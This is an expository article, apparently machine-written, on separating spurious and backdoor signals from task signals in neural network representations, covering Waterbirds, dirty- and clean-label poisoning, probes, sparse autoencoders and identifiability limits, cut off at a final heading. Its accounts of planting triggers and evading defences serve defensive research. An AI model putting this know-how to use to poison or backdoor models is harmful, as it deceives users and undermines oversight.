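# Separating spurious from task-relevant signals in a model's hidden representations

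## Spurious signals, backdoors and hidden representations

A neural network classifier learns from examples, each an input paired with its correct answer, or label. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the labels, and the network uses whatever properties of the inputs make that possible. Some of these properties belong to the task, but others predict the label only in the training data. Those that do so by accident, because of how the data were collected, are called spurious features. An attacker can also create such properties by tampering with the data. This can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a cue the attacker chose, called the trigger.

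One general remedy for both spurious signals and backdoors is to find the unwanted signal in the network's internal activations, separate it from the signals that the task needs, and then ignore or remove it. This works only if several conditions are met at once, and any of them can fail even when the others are met.

### A bird classifier and a film-review classifier

The standard natural case is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) lists gulls, pelicans and mallards among the waterbirds, and describes the water backgrounds as oceans and lakes and the land backgrounds as forests. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds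 on land. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both.

Combining bird type and background gives four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary image network on these images until it classified all of them correctly. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, with the groups weighted as in training, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it did worst, was only 60.0%. Birds on the wrong background are rare, so errors on them have little effect on the average.

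Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) define the distinction formally in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. Suppose an input *x* with label *y* splits into two parts, *x*ᶜ and *x*ˢ. The part *x*ᶜ is task-relevant (they say "core") if its distribution given the label is the same in training and in testing, P_train(*x*ᶜ | *y*) = P_test(*x*ᶜ | *y*). The part *x*ˢ is spurious if its distribution given the label differs between the two, P_train(*x*ˢ | *y*) ≠ P_test(*x*ˢ | *y*). Under this definition, whether a feature such as an image's background is spurious depends on the conditions in which someone will use the model, and the training data may not reveal those conditions.

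An attacker can plant a spurious signal in a classifier's training data. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an attacker who inserts the meaningless word "mb" into favourable film reviews and labels them negative. A sentiment classifier trained on these reviews along with correctly labelled ones learns to associate "mb" with the negative label. The attacker can later make it classify any favourable review as negative by adding the word.

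Researchers measure such an attack by its success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output, and by the model's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. In one sentiment experiment in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), trigger words flipped the backdoored model's predictions on 100% of the test sentences, compared with 4.2% for a model without the backdoor. Clean accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 92.9%. Someone who tested only ordinary sentences would have seen a drop of 1.4 points and had little reason to suspect a backdoor.

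The "mb" attack is an instance of dirty-label poisoning, since the attacker changes labels. In clean-label poisoning the labels stay correct. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, write the two as sets. Let *t*(*x*) be the input with the trigger inserted, *y*ₛ the class the attacker wants to misdirect and *y*ₜ the target:

- dirty-label: take examples of class *y*ₛ and train on (*t*(*x*), *y*ₜ);
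- clean-label: take examples that already belong to *y*ₜ and train on (*t*(*x*), *y*ₜ).

A clean-label attacker would thus put "mb" into reviews that really are negative. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) points out that a person reading them finds no explicit inconsistency between text and label. Clean-label poisoning also resembles Waterbirds more closely than dirty-label poisoning does, because in both the unwanted signal and the task-relevant one mostly indicate the same answer during training. In a dirty-label example, the two signals contradict each other, and the model has to follow the trigger to predict the given label.

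### Hidden representations and how to read them

Between input and output, a network computes a series of vectors, one or more at each layer. The vector of activations at a given layer is the input's hidden representation at that layer. In image classifiers, researchers usually study the second-to-last layer, where a simple final step turns the vector into a class. In transformers, the type of language model now in use, they usually study the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this stream as a running sum to which each layer adds its contribution.

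A single coordinate of such a vector seldom has one clear meaning, so researchers often look at directions instead. The classic illustration, which Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, take from early language models, is that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". The difference is a direction for gender. Film-review sentiment also has a direction in several small language models. On this picture a hidden representation *h* is approximately a weighted sum,

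*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …,

where each φ is the direction of one feature and its weight α says how strongly the input has it. For the backdoored review classifier one would hope to find sentiment along one direction and "mb" along another.

The idea that features are directions is an approximation. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, on which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as language models that place the days of the week around a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" for these models but grants that directions approximate many features well. Many researchers also suspect that networks store more features than their vectors have dimensions, a hypothesis called superposition. If so, the directions could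 be only nearly perpendicular, and a change along one would slightly disturb others, which would make signals harder to separate.

With the trigger in hand, finding a candidate direction for a backdoor is easy. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) takes inputs that the model classifies correctly, adds the trigger to each, and averages the hidden representations with and without it. The backdoor direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

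*d* = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖.

A defender who has never seen the trigger cannot compute this and needs some other way in.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from hidden representations. A linear probe has the form *ŷ* = *g*(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the hidden representation, *W* and *b* are learned in training, and *g* turns the result into a prediction. Trained on the bird network's representations with background labels, it would learn to predict "water" or "land". Barez and colleagues describe a probe for a language model with a hidden policy that a date in the prompt switches on. The probe's makers had no triggered examples to train on. They used paired statements in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and took the difference between the model's average activations on the yes and no versions.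 Scores along that direction ranked triggered inputs above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but later layers may never use it, and the probe may have learned something merely correlated with the property. Probing is also limited in practice because the researcher must decide beforehand which property to look for, a shortcoming listed in *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

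Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not need that decision. An SAE is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ,

where *m* is much larger than the dimension of *h* but nearly all the weights *z* are zero for any one input. In the basic version, training minimises the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the weights, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁, with *ĥ* the reconstruction and λ setting how strongly the penalty counts. Researchers then inspect the inputs on which each dictionary entry is active and give it a name. The best-known entry, from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up steers the model's text towards the bridge. The dictionaries are not fixed facts about a model, however. According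 to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their entries.

The entry in the bridge example both signals a topic and controls the output, but a feature can do one without the other. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, make this distinction precise for backdoors. They study language models in which a harmless trigger, the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", makes an English text continue in French. A feature is a detector if it reliably tells triggered prompts from other text, including ordinary requests for translation. A detector is enough to flag triggered prompts. Repairing the model requires a causal handle, which is a feature that stops the switch to French when suppressed or produces the switch without the trigger when amplified.

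### A spurious feature made on purpose

He and colleagues argue that backdoor poisoning is a case of spurious correlation. They compare it with a correlation that arose naturally in a task where models judge whether one sentence contradicts another. The crowd workers who wrote the training examples often used words such as "nobody" and "never" in the contradictions, and models learned to answer "contradiction" whenever such a word appeared. An attacker who plants the trigger "mb" creates the same kind of link deliberately. In both cases the model does well on most inputs but fails when the cue appears in an input with a different correct label.

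The same statistic picks up both. For a word *a* and a label *y*, He and colleagues compute

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p̂* is the share of examples containing *a* that have label *y*, *p* is the share of *y* in the data as a whole, and *n* is the number of examples containing *a*. If "mb" occurs in 100 reviews, all labelled negative, and half of all reviews are negative, then *z* = 0.5/0.05 = 10, far outside what chance would produce. But "dreadful" might score as high, and few people would call it spurious in a film review. The statistic measures how strong an association is and leaves open whether the model ought to use it.

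A natural feature can also act as a backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) treat a trigger as "simply another feature" and cite a backdoor that nobody planted, in which pasting antlers onto a picture from a common image collection makes classifiers more likely to answer "deer". They conclude that no method can tell a trigger from a natural feature without some assumption about the data or the attack.

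Despite their similarities, backdoors differ from ordinary spurious correlations in two ways that matter to a defender. The first is that triggers can be almost absent from the data, whereas every image in Waterbirds has a background, and the few that break the pattern are the informative ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of up to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, though 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 made up 0.00016% of the training text. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share, so the share an attacker needs shrinks as datasets grow. Much research on classifiers uses far higher proportions (He and colleagues poison 20% of their training examples), and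 a defence that finds a fifth of the data may not find a handful of documents. Rarity also makes backdoors harder to detect by testing. A test set with some waterbirds on land can show that a bird classifier relies on the background, but an ordinary test set contains no triggers and so can't reveal a backdoor.

The second difference is that attackers can adapt a backdoor to a new defence, whereas backgrounds do not change in response to a new method for discounting them. An attacker who knows that a defence looks for triggered examples as a distinct cluster in a hidden layer can design a trigger that forms no such cluster, and Khaddaj and colleagues cite attacks that do this. Success against existing attacks is therefore weaker evidence that a method will keep working than success against existing backgrounds is.

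Backdoors are a better test case for separation than natural spurious features, because the unwanted signal is known exactly. An experimenter can add the trigger to any input, remove it, and measure what changes in the hidden representation and the output. With a natural spurious feature, it is often unclear which parts of the signal are spurious and which are relevant to the task.

### The argument for separation

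Five premises support the conclusion that a method can find the unwanted signal in the hidden representations and neutralise it while the model still does its task. Weaker aims need fewer premises. For example, a filter that just rejects suspicious inputs needs only premises 1 and 3.

1. *Something marks one signal as unwanted.* In Waterbirds the mark comes from the few images in which bird and background disagree. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) also trains networks without those images, and then the labels fit "classify the background" as well as they fit "classify the bird". The evidence here consists largely of theorems about identifiability, that is, about whether the available data, however plentiful, determine which signal is which. Many of them concern data from several environments, parts of the data in which the spurious feature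 is tied to the label differently.

2. *The model has also learned the task-relevant features.* If the bird network never learned to represent the bird, discounting the background leaves it with nothing to go on. Experiments that search for task-relevant features in networks with poor worst-group accuracy test this premise. So do the comparisons by Barsbey and colleagues of how training settings, above all the size of the learning steps, affect the use of such features.

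3. *The unwanted signal leaves a trace by which one can find it.* The most common form of this premise is latent separability, the assumption that triggered and clean examples form distinct clusters in a hidden layer. Another form is that the network learns the trigger unusually early in training. Attacks designed to remove the trace are the hardest test, and the trials in which Zeng and colleagues run the same defences against dirty-label and clean-label poisoning also bear on it.

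4. *The components that carry the unwanted signal are ones the task does not need.* Components may be neurons, directions or dictionary entries of an SAE. A trigger could have machinery of its own, or it could redirect machinery that the model uses for ordinary work, as a switch into French might use whatever normally produces French. Antoun and colleagues test individual components by suppressing and amplifying them. Zeng and colleagues compare clean and poisoned models, with and without the trigger, to sort features by the role they play.

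5. *One can remove the signal without taking task information with it.* Removal of this kind is called erasure: changing the representations so that a given property can no longer be read from them. Correlation is the obstacle. If most waterbirds in the data are on water, whatever predicts "water" also partly predicts "waterbird", and an operation that deletes the first may damage the second. Theorems on erasure state how much damage is unavoidable, and experiments measure worst-group or clean accuracy after the operation. Barez and colleagues warn that erasure in practice can leave part of the target behind or alter other concepts, so a change in behaviour afterwards does not by itself establish what the operation removed.

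## What it means for two signals to be separate

Researchers call signals inside a network "separable", "disentangled" or "decoupled", and they use these words for at least four different properties. Take a task signal *c*, such as the class of an input, and an unwanted signal *t*, such as a trigger, in the same hidden layer. The two signals may be:

- *readable*, if a classifier that receives only the hidden representation can tell examples with the signal from examples without it;
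- *orthogonal*, if their directions *u* and *v* meet at a right angle, so that *u*·*v* = 0;
- *independent*, if the value of one carries no information about the value of the other, so that P(*c*, *t*) = P(*c*)P(*t*);
- *selectively removable*, if suppressing one leaves the behaviour that the other drives unchanged.

Fixing spurious features and backdoors requires selective removal. The other three properties are easier to check, but none guarantees selective removal. Latent separability is a stricter form of readability because it requires triggered examples to form a cluster that a defender can find without labels.

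Papers use "separable" in different senses. In *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), "linear separability" means that a linear probe can read a concept, which the paper says does not guarantee a direction suitable for manipulating it. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats concepts as approximately separable when their inner product, adjusted for the covariance of the representations, is near zero, which is a form of orthogonality. *FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to selective removal, using gates that amplify or suppress one group of features while the task stays fixed. "Causally separable" describes the concepts rather than the network. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) calls two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values is well defined.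 Language and gender are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist.

### Directions that overlap

Suppose a hidden layer has two dimensions and computes

*h* = *c*·*u* + *t*·*v*, with *u* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose a hidden state is *c*(1, 0) + *t*(0.6, 0.8), where the class *c* is +1 or −1, and *t* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. The class direction (1, 0) and the trigger direction (0.6, 0.8) both have length one, and their inner product is 0.6, so they are far from orthogonal. Without the trigger, the two classes lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). With it, they lie at (1.6, 0.8) and (−0.4, 0.8).

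The usual way to delete a direction is orthogonal projection, which subtracts the component of *h* along *v*, giving *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*. This removes the trigger, but it also removes the class direction's component along *v*, leaving *u* − 0.6*v* = (0.64, −0.48), a vector of length 0.8. A probe could still read the class, but a later layer that reads the class from the first coordinate now gets 0.64 instead of 1.

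A different subtraction avoids this loss. The class contributes nothing to the second coordinate *x*₂, which therefore equals 0.8*t*, and *x*₂/0.8 recovers *t* exactly. The operation

*x* − *v*·(*x*₂/0.8)

removes the trigger and leaves *c*·*u* intact. It takes (−0.4, 0.8), for instance, to (−1, 0). This is an oblique projection: it slides each point along *v* until the point reaches the line of *u*, which *v* does not meet at a right angle.

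Overlap between the two directions therefore doesn't by itself prevent separation. But the oblique projection requires knowing which direction to preserve as well as which to delete. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) points out that LEACE, a leading erasure method, also generally projects obliquely. Overlap matters for reading a signal too. A probe along *u* returns *c* + 0.6*t*, which mixes the trigger into the class, while the probe *x*₁ − 0.75*x*₂ returns *c* alone.

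In image networks, individual neurons can mix signals that a change of coordinates separates. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) studied a pretrained ResNet-50's representations of Waterbirds images. A linear layer could predict both the bird type and the background well from these representations. An ordinary linear classifier for the bird type had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2%. Keeping only the 100 neurons (of 2,048) that responded most to the bird's pixels raised this to 67.7%. The researchers then trained a linear map that split each representation into a part for the bird, a part for the background and a remainder. A classifier on the bird part reached 78.7%, which rose to 81.7% when they kept only that part's 20 main directions of variation. Classifiers trained on data with balanced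 backgrounds reached 82.9%.

Darbinyan and colleagues use "disentangling" to mean making the bird and background parts of a representation statistically independent. Bird and background are correlated in the original data, so parts that captured both correctly could not be independent there. The researchers therefore enforced independence on a resampled training set in which all four combinations of bird type and background were equally common. The method needs a background label for every training image.

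### A signal that no linear probe can read

Whether a signal is readable depends on the kind of classifier allowed. Suppose a layer records whether each of two words is present as *a* and *b*, each +1 or −1, so that *h* = (*a*, *b*). Suppose also that the trigger counts as present when exactly one of the words appears (exclusive or, XOR). The triggered inputs lie at two opposite corners of a square, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the others lie at the remaining corners, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). No straight line separates the two groups, and the best one gets three of the four points right. Both groups also have the same average, (0, 0), so subtracting one average from the other gives no direction. A later nonlinear layer can still compute the product *ab*, which is −1 exactly when the trigger is present.

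A similar case is a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, report that linear probes classified squares as black, white or empty with about 75% accuracy, some of which can come from recognising empty squares. Nonlinear probes reached over 98%, which suggested that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. But linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, were more than 99% accurate. The network therefore encoded whose disc it was linearly, and the disc's colour, which researchers had first looked for, is the XOR of that property and whose turn it is.

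The network also used that code. When Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations along these directions to flip a disc, the predicted moves averaged 0.10 errors against the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the push. One can guess the right description from the rules of Othello, but a defender who does not know the trigger has no such guide, so a failed linear probe is weak evidence that the signal is absent. More flexible probes would catch the XOR, but Barez and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise, even when the representation does not contain the information.

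### A trigger that occurs with only one class

*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that in three or more dimensions, neither orthogonality nor independence implies the other. Its example is a set of points spread evenly over a unit sphere. The coordinate axes are at right angles, but the coordinates depend on each other, since a point whose first coordinate is close to 1 must have the others close to 0.

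Clean-label poisoning produces the same mismatch. Suppose the trigger direction in the two-dimensional layer is now *v* = (0, 1), at a right angle to *u*. The classes are equally common, and the trigger appears in a fifth of the positive examples and in none of the negative ones. Although the directions are orthogonal, the signals are dependent because every triggered example is positive.

If one knows *v*, this dependence does no harm, because setting the second coordinate to zero deletes the trigger and leaves the class untouched. But *v* is difficult to find from the data. The triggered examples average (1, 1) and the untriggered ones (−1/9, 0), so the difference between the averages is (10/9, 1), which contains more of the class than of the trigger. Projecting out this direction orthogonally shrinks the class vector to length 0.67 and the trigger vector to length 0.74. A defender who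 has the trigger can avoid this error by comparing the same inputs with and without it, because the class cancels out.

### Separate signals, joint behaviour

Two signals can be readable, orthogonal and independent and still not be selectively removable. Suppose a film-review classifier stores *h* = (*a*, *b*), where *a* is +1 for a word of praise and −1 for a word of blame, and *b* is −1 if the word is negated, as in "not good", and +1 otherwise. Let all four combinations be equally common. Each signal then has its own coordinate and is independent of the other, but the later layers need the product *ab* to judge the review. Suppressing negation by fixing *b* at +1 makes the classifier treat "not good" as praise and get half the reviews wrong. Setting *b* to 0 makes the product always 0, so the classifier can't tell positive reviews from negative ones. Whether a signal can be selectively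 removed depends on what later layers do with the signals, so measurements of the hidden layer alone can't establish it.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests whether later layers use the information a probe reads. The probe predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The paper split the probe's direction into sparse autoencoder features and ranked them by their alignment with the probe, then separately by how sensitive the model's output is to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Suppressing features that ranked high on both flipped the model's answer in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random features.

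Choosing directions by their effect on later layers can narrow this gap between detecting a concept and influencing the output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted linear probes to the directions with the largest downstream effect. The probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering the model along the probes' directions worked substantially better. Much of what an ordinary probe picks up therefore predicts the concept but has little influence on the output.

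### More features than dimensions

A space of *m* dimensions has room for at most *m* mutually orthogonal directions. If a network represents more features than that, which is called superposition, some of their directions must overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When most features were active on most inputs, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Overlap causes errors mainly when overlapping features are active together, so it causes fewer errors when features are rarer.

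The simplest case stores two independent features in one dimension as *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂, where each feature equals 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a decoder that takes the positive part of *h* for *f*₁ and the positive part of −*h* for *f*₂ is wrong only when both features are active, which happens with probability *p*². The best linear decoder explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. Linear probes can therefore miss a signal stored in superposition, as they can with XOR.

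For larger spaces there is a lower limit on the overlap. If *d* directions of length one share *m* dimensions, with *d* greater than *m*, the largest inner product between any two of them, ignoring sign, is at least

√((*d* − *m*) / (*m*(*d* − 1))),

a result known as the Welch bound. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions this is only 0.03. The overlaps add up, though. A companion bound puts the sum of squared overlaps over all ordered pairs at *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m* or more, which here comes to 9 per feature. Exact orthogonality is therefore impossible for such a set, while near-orthogonality between any two features is cheap. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03 too. This is why, as Lee and colleagues recount, the discovery that random concepts are nearly orthogonal weakened earlier claims that had rested on the near-orthogonality of concept directions.

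Superposition also limits the oblique projection. A linear operation can delete *v* and leave all other feature directions unchanged only if *v* is not a weighted sum of those directions. When a layer has more features than dimensions, *v* usually is such a sum. For example, if three unit vectors lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, each is minus the sum of the other two, so deleting one must alter at least one of the others. Removing a trigger from such a layer will therefore usually alter other features, and the effect on the task depends on how much it relies on them.

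Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, put a limit on the disturbance. In their model the hidden state is a sum of feature directions, and later layers read each feature along its own direction. They change one feature by an amount δ and compare the output with what it would be if the features did not interfere. Averaged over features, the expected squared discrepancy is at most

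½‖*A*‖²·E‖(*G* − *I*)*Z*‖² + ½‖*A*‖²·δ²(*d* − 1)μ,

where *Z* holds the feature values, *A* maps them to the output, *G* is the table of inner products between the directions, *I* is the identity matrix and μ is the average squared overlap between two different directions. The first term is interference already present before the change, and the second comes from the change itself. Since this is an upper bound, small overlaps guarantee limited spill-over, but large ones do not prove that there is much. Reading each feature along its own direction is also the crude method that returned *c* + 0.6*t* in the two-dimensional example, and a network may have learned a better one.

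Experiments by Miller and colleagues suggest that features do not become more orthogonal on their own. The features in an SAE dictionary for Gemma 2 2B overlapped most when training did not penalize overlap. When the researchers added a penalty and fine-tuned the model around the new dictionary, accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed about the same and edits to single features became more isolated. In one problem about a letter-writer named Mike, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still reached the correct answer.

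### Scores for disentanglement

Older work examines whether a network gives a separate coordinate to each factor of variation in its inputs, such as an object's shape or colour. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) computes seven scores for this on more than 14,000 trained models. It also measures total correlation, which depends only on the coordinates. In the table, mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

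| Score | What it measures | Closest property |
|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | Accuracy of a linear classifier that guesses which factor the experimenter held fixed | Readable |
| FactorVAE | Accuracy of the same guess, made from the coordinate that varies least | Readable |
| Mutual Information Gap (MIG) | For each factor, the gap in mutual information between its best and second-best coordinates | Readable, from one coordinate |
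| SAP | The same gap, in prediction error | Readable, from one coordinate |
| DCI | Whether each coordinate predicts only one factor, whether only one coordinate predicts each factor, and how accurate the predictions are | Readable |
| Modularity | Whether each coordinate has mutual information with only one factor | Independent, between a coordinate and the other factors |
| Total correlation | Distance of the coordinates' joint distribution from the product of their separate distributions | Independent |
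| Interventional Robustness Score (IRS) | How little the representation of one factor moves when the experimenter changes others in the input | Selectively removable, but tested at the input |

These scores do not measure orthogonality between learned directions, because the coordinate axes are at right angles by construction. The overlap μ is more suitable for that. The scores also do not test how suppressing a signal inside the network affects its behaviour. Locatello and colleagues found that the scores do not always agree on which models are disentangled. They also proved that no unsupervised method can guarantee disentanglement without assumptions about the model and the data.

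The disentanglement part of DCI shows how such a score works. For one coordinate *i*, let *R*ᵢⱼ be its importance for predicting factor *j*, scaled so that the values sum to 1 over the factors. The score is

*D*ᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ *R*ᵢⱼ log *R*ᵢⱼ,

with the logarithm taken to the base of the number of factors. If the coordinate predicts one factor only, *D*ᵢ is 1, and if it is equally useful for all of them, *D*ᵢ is 0.

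Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether good scores of this kind predict selective removal. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained SAEs and probes on the activations of two language models. Most SAE features were sensitive to a single concept, so disentanglement was high. Completeness, the part of DCI that measures whether one feature suffices for each concept, was low, and a probe generally needed about ten features before its accuracy levelled off. Steering the top feature for a concept often changed several other concepts in the output as well. This happened even though the features' effects hardly interacted, so having separate effects on the network did not make the features selective.

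Low completeness is a further problem for a defender, since suppressing one feature may leave others that carry the same signal. Naowarat and colleagues measure this as leakage, the accuracy with which a new probe can predict a concept from outside the subspace assigned to it. They estimated a subspace for gender from biographies processed by the language model BERT. Both logistic regression and LEACE found subspaces from which a probe could predict gender as well as from the full representation, but with logistic regression, much of the information also remained outside the subspace. A concept therefore does not always have a single location. A companion measure, interference, is the error of a new probe for a second concept after the first is deleted. It is closer to a test of selective removal, although it still tests a new probe rather than the model's own behaviour.

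Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measure behaviour directly. Their images join a handwritten digit, which is the spurious part, to a photograph of an object, which determines the label. They replace one part with the same part of another image and record the change in the output, called *E*_core when they replace the object and *E*_spu when they replace the digit. Their Core Effect Percentage, the average of *E*_core/(*E*_core + *E*_spu), was 69.9% for an ordinary network and 95.6% for one trained on data where the digit did not predict the label. Retraining only the final layer of the ordinary network on balanced data raised it to 81.6%.

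Chew and Wang traced the limit to a step that averages each feature over all positions in the image. The two signals were separable before that step, because a feature responded to the digit at some positions and to the object at others, but averaging entangled them. When Chew and Wang replaced the average with a learned weighting of positions and retrained the final layer, the percentage rose to 95.2%.

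## What data must contain to show which signal is spurious

Premise 1 of the argument for separation holds only if something marks one signal as unwanted. Ordinary training data can lack such a mark, and collecting more of the same data does not add one. Other kinds of data can provide it, such as data from several environments, labels for the spurious feature, or two versions of the same input, but each requires its own assumptions.

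### Two factors and their rotation

The most general impossibility result concerns data without labels. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) model an observation *x*, such as an image, as generated from a few independent factors *z*, such as an object's shape and its background. They prove that with two or more factors, there are infinitely many invertible functions *f* for which *f*(*z*) has the same distribution as *z*, but every coordinate of *f*(*z*) depends on every factor.

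Two Gaussian factors show why. Let *z*₁ stand for the shape of a bird and *z*₂ for the colour of the background, and let both be independent standard normal variables. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(*z*₁² + *z*₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the plane leaves it unchanged. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

*u*₁ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2, *u*₂ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2.

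These are again independent standard normal variables, but each mixes shape and background. Changing the background by one unit moves both by 0.71.

Suppose a program draws images from *z*. A second program could take *u*, rotate it back to *z*, and pass the result to the first. Both programs produce the same images with the same frequencies. A representation that recovers *z* separates the factors of the first program but entangles those of the second, and nothing in the images shows which program made them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this holds even with infinite data. The example has only two factors, so the same problem arises for a defender who only wants to separate one unwanted signal from everything else.

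For factors with other distributions, the proof converts each one to a Gaussian through its cumulative distribution function. It then mixes all the factors with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries, and converts the results back. The theorem assumes independent factors, but bird and background are correlated in Waterbirds. At least for Gaussian factors, correlation doesn't help separate them, because if they have mean zero and covariance Σ, the map Σ^(1/2)*Q*Σ^(−1/2) preserves their distribution for every rotation *Q*.

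The theorem doesn't rule out that a training method might happen to recover the factors people have in mind, on the kinds of data people care about. Locatello and colleagues tested this with six variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Each variant adds a penalty meant to separate the factors into different numbers. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

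Lucky runs could not be reliably identified without labels, because none of the measures available, such as the reconstruction error, clearly tracked the disentanglement scores. Settings that had scored well on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice on another in only 59.3% of trials. The datasets were mostly simple synthetic images, so we can infer little about what large pretrained networks tend to learn. The results do show that training with a penalty meant to separate factors does not guarantee that a network separates the intended ones.

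### Triggers that resemble natural features

Labels narrow the choice. If the label depends only on the bird's shape, *z*₁ predicts it better than *u*₁ does. But labels do not help against an unwanted signal that also predicts the label, and attackers design triggers to predict it.

Many defences borrow from robust statistics and treat poisoned examples as outliers. The guarantees in robust statistics depend on knowing how clean data are distributed, for instance that they are roughly Gaussian. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that nobody has such a description of photographs, and argue that without one, a trigger is indistinguishable from a feature that was already in the data.

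In their main example, they created a backdoor by pasting computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the model's prediction towards "cat". Every poisoned image was a correctly labelled cat with a hat, which could occur in a dataset nobody had tampered with. In another example, they left the training data unchanged. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else is enough to make a model predict "tennis ball".

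These examples illustrate a real difficulty, but they don't prove that it can't be overcome. Film reviews pose the same problem, since "mb" and "dreadful" can be equally strong signs of a negative label.

Defences therefore rest on assumptions. Khaddaj and colleagues find four kinds in existing work, and a way to break each:

- *Latent separability*, which an attacker can deliberately violate.
- *A trigger of limited form*, such as a small patch or a faint change to the pixels. The hat is neither, yet it looks natural.
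- *No benefit to clean accuracy.* Some defences assume that poisoned examples do not help the model on clean ones. A clean-label example can help, because it is also a correctly labelled member of its class.
- *Widespread natural features.* Some defences assume that the features needed for good accuracy each occur in more examples than the attacker can alter. They can then guarantee that no attack of that size succeeds. But real datasets contain many useful features that occur in only a few examples, so in practice the guarantee covers small attacks only.

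Cryptographers have also proved that, under standard assumptions about which problems are computationally hard, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect by querying the model.

### The strongest feature as the backdoor

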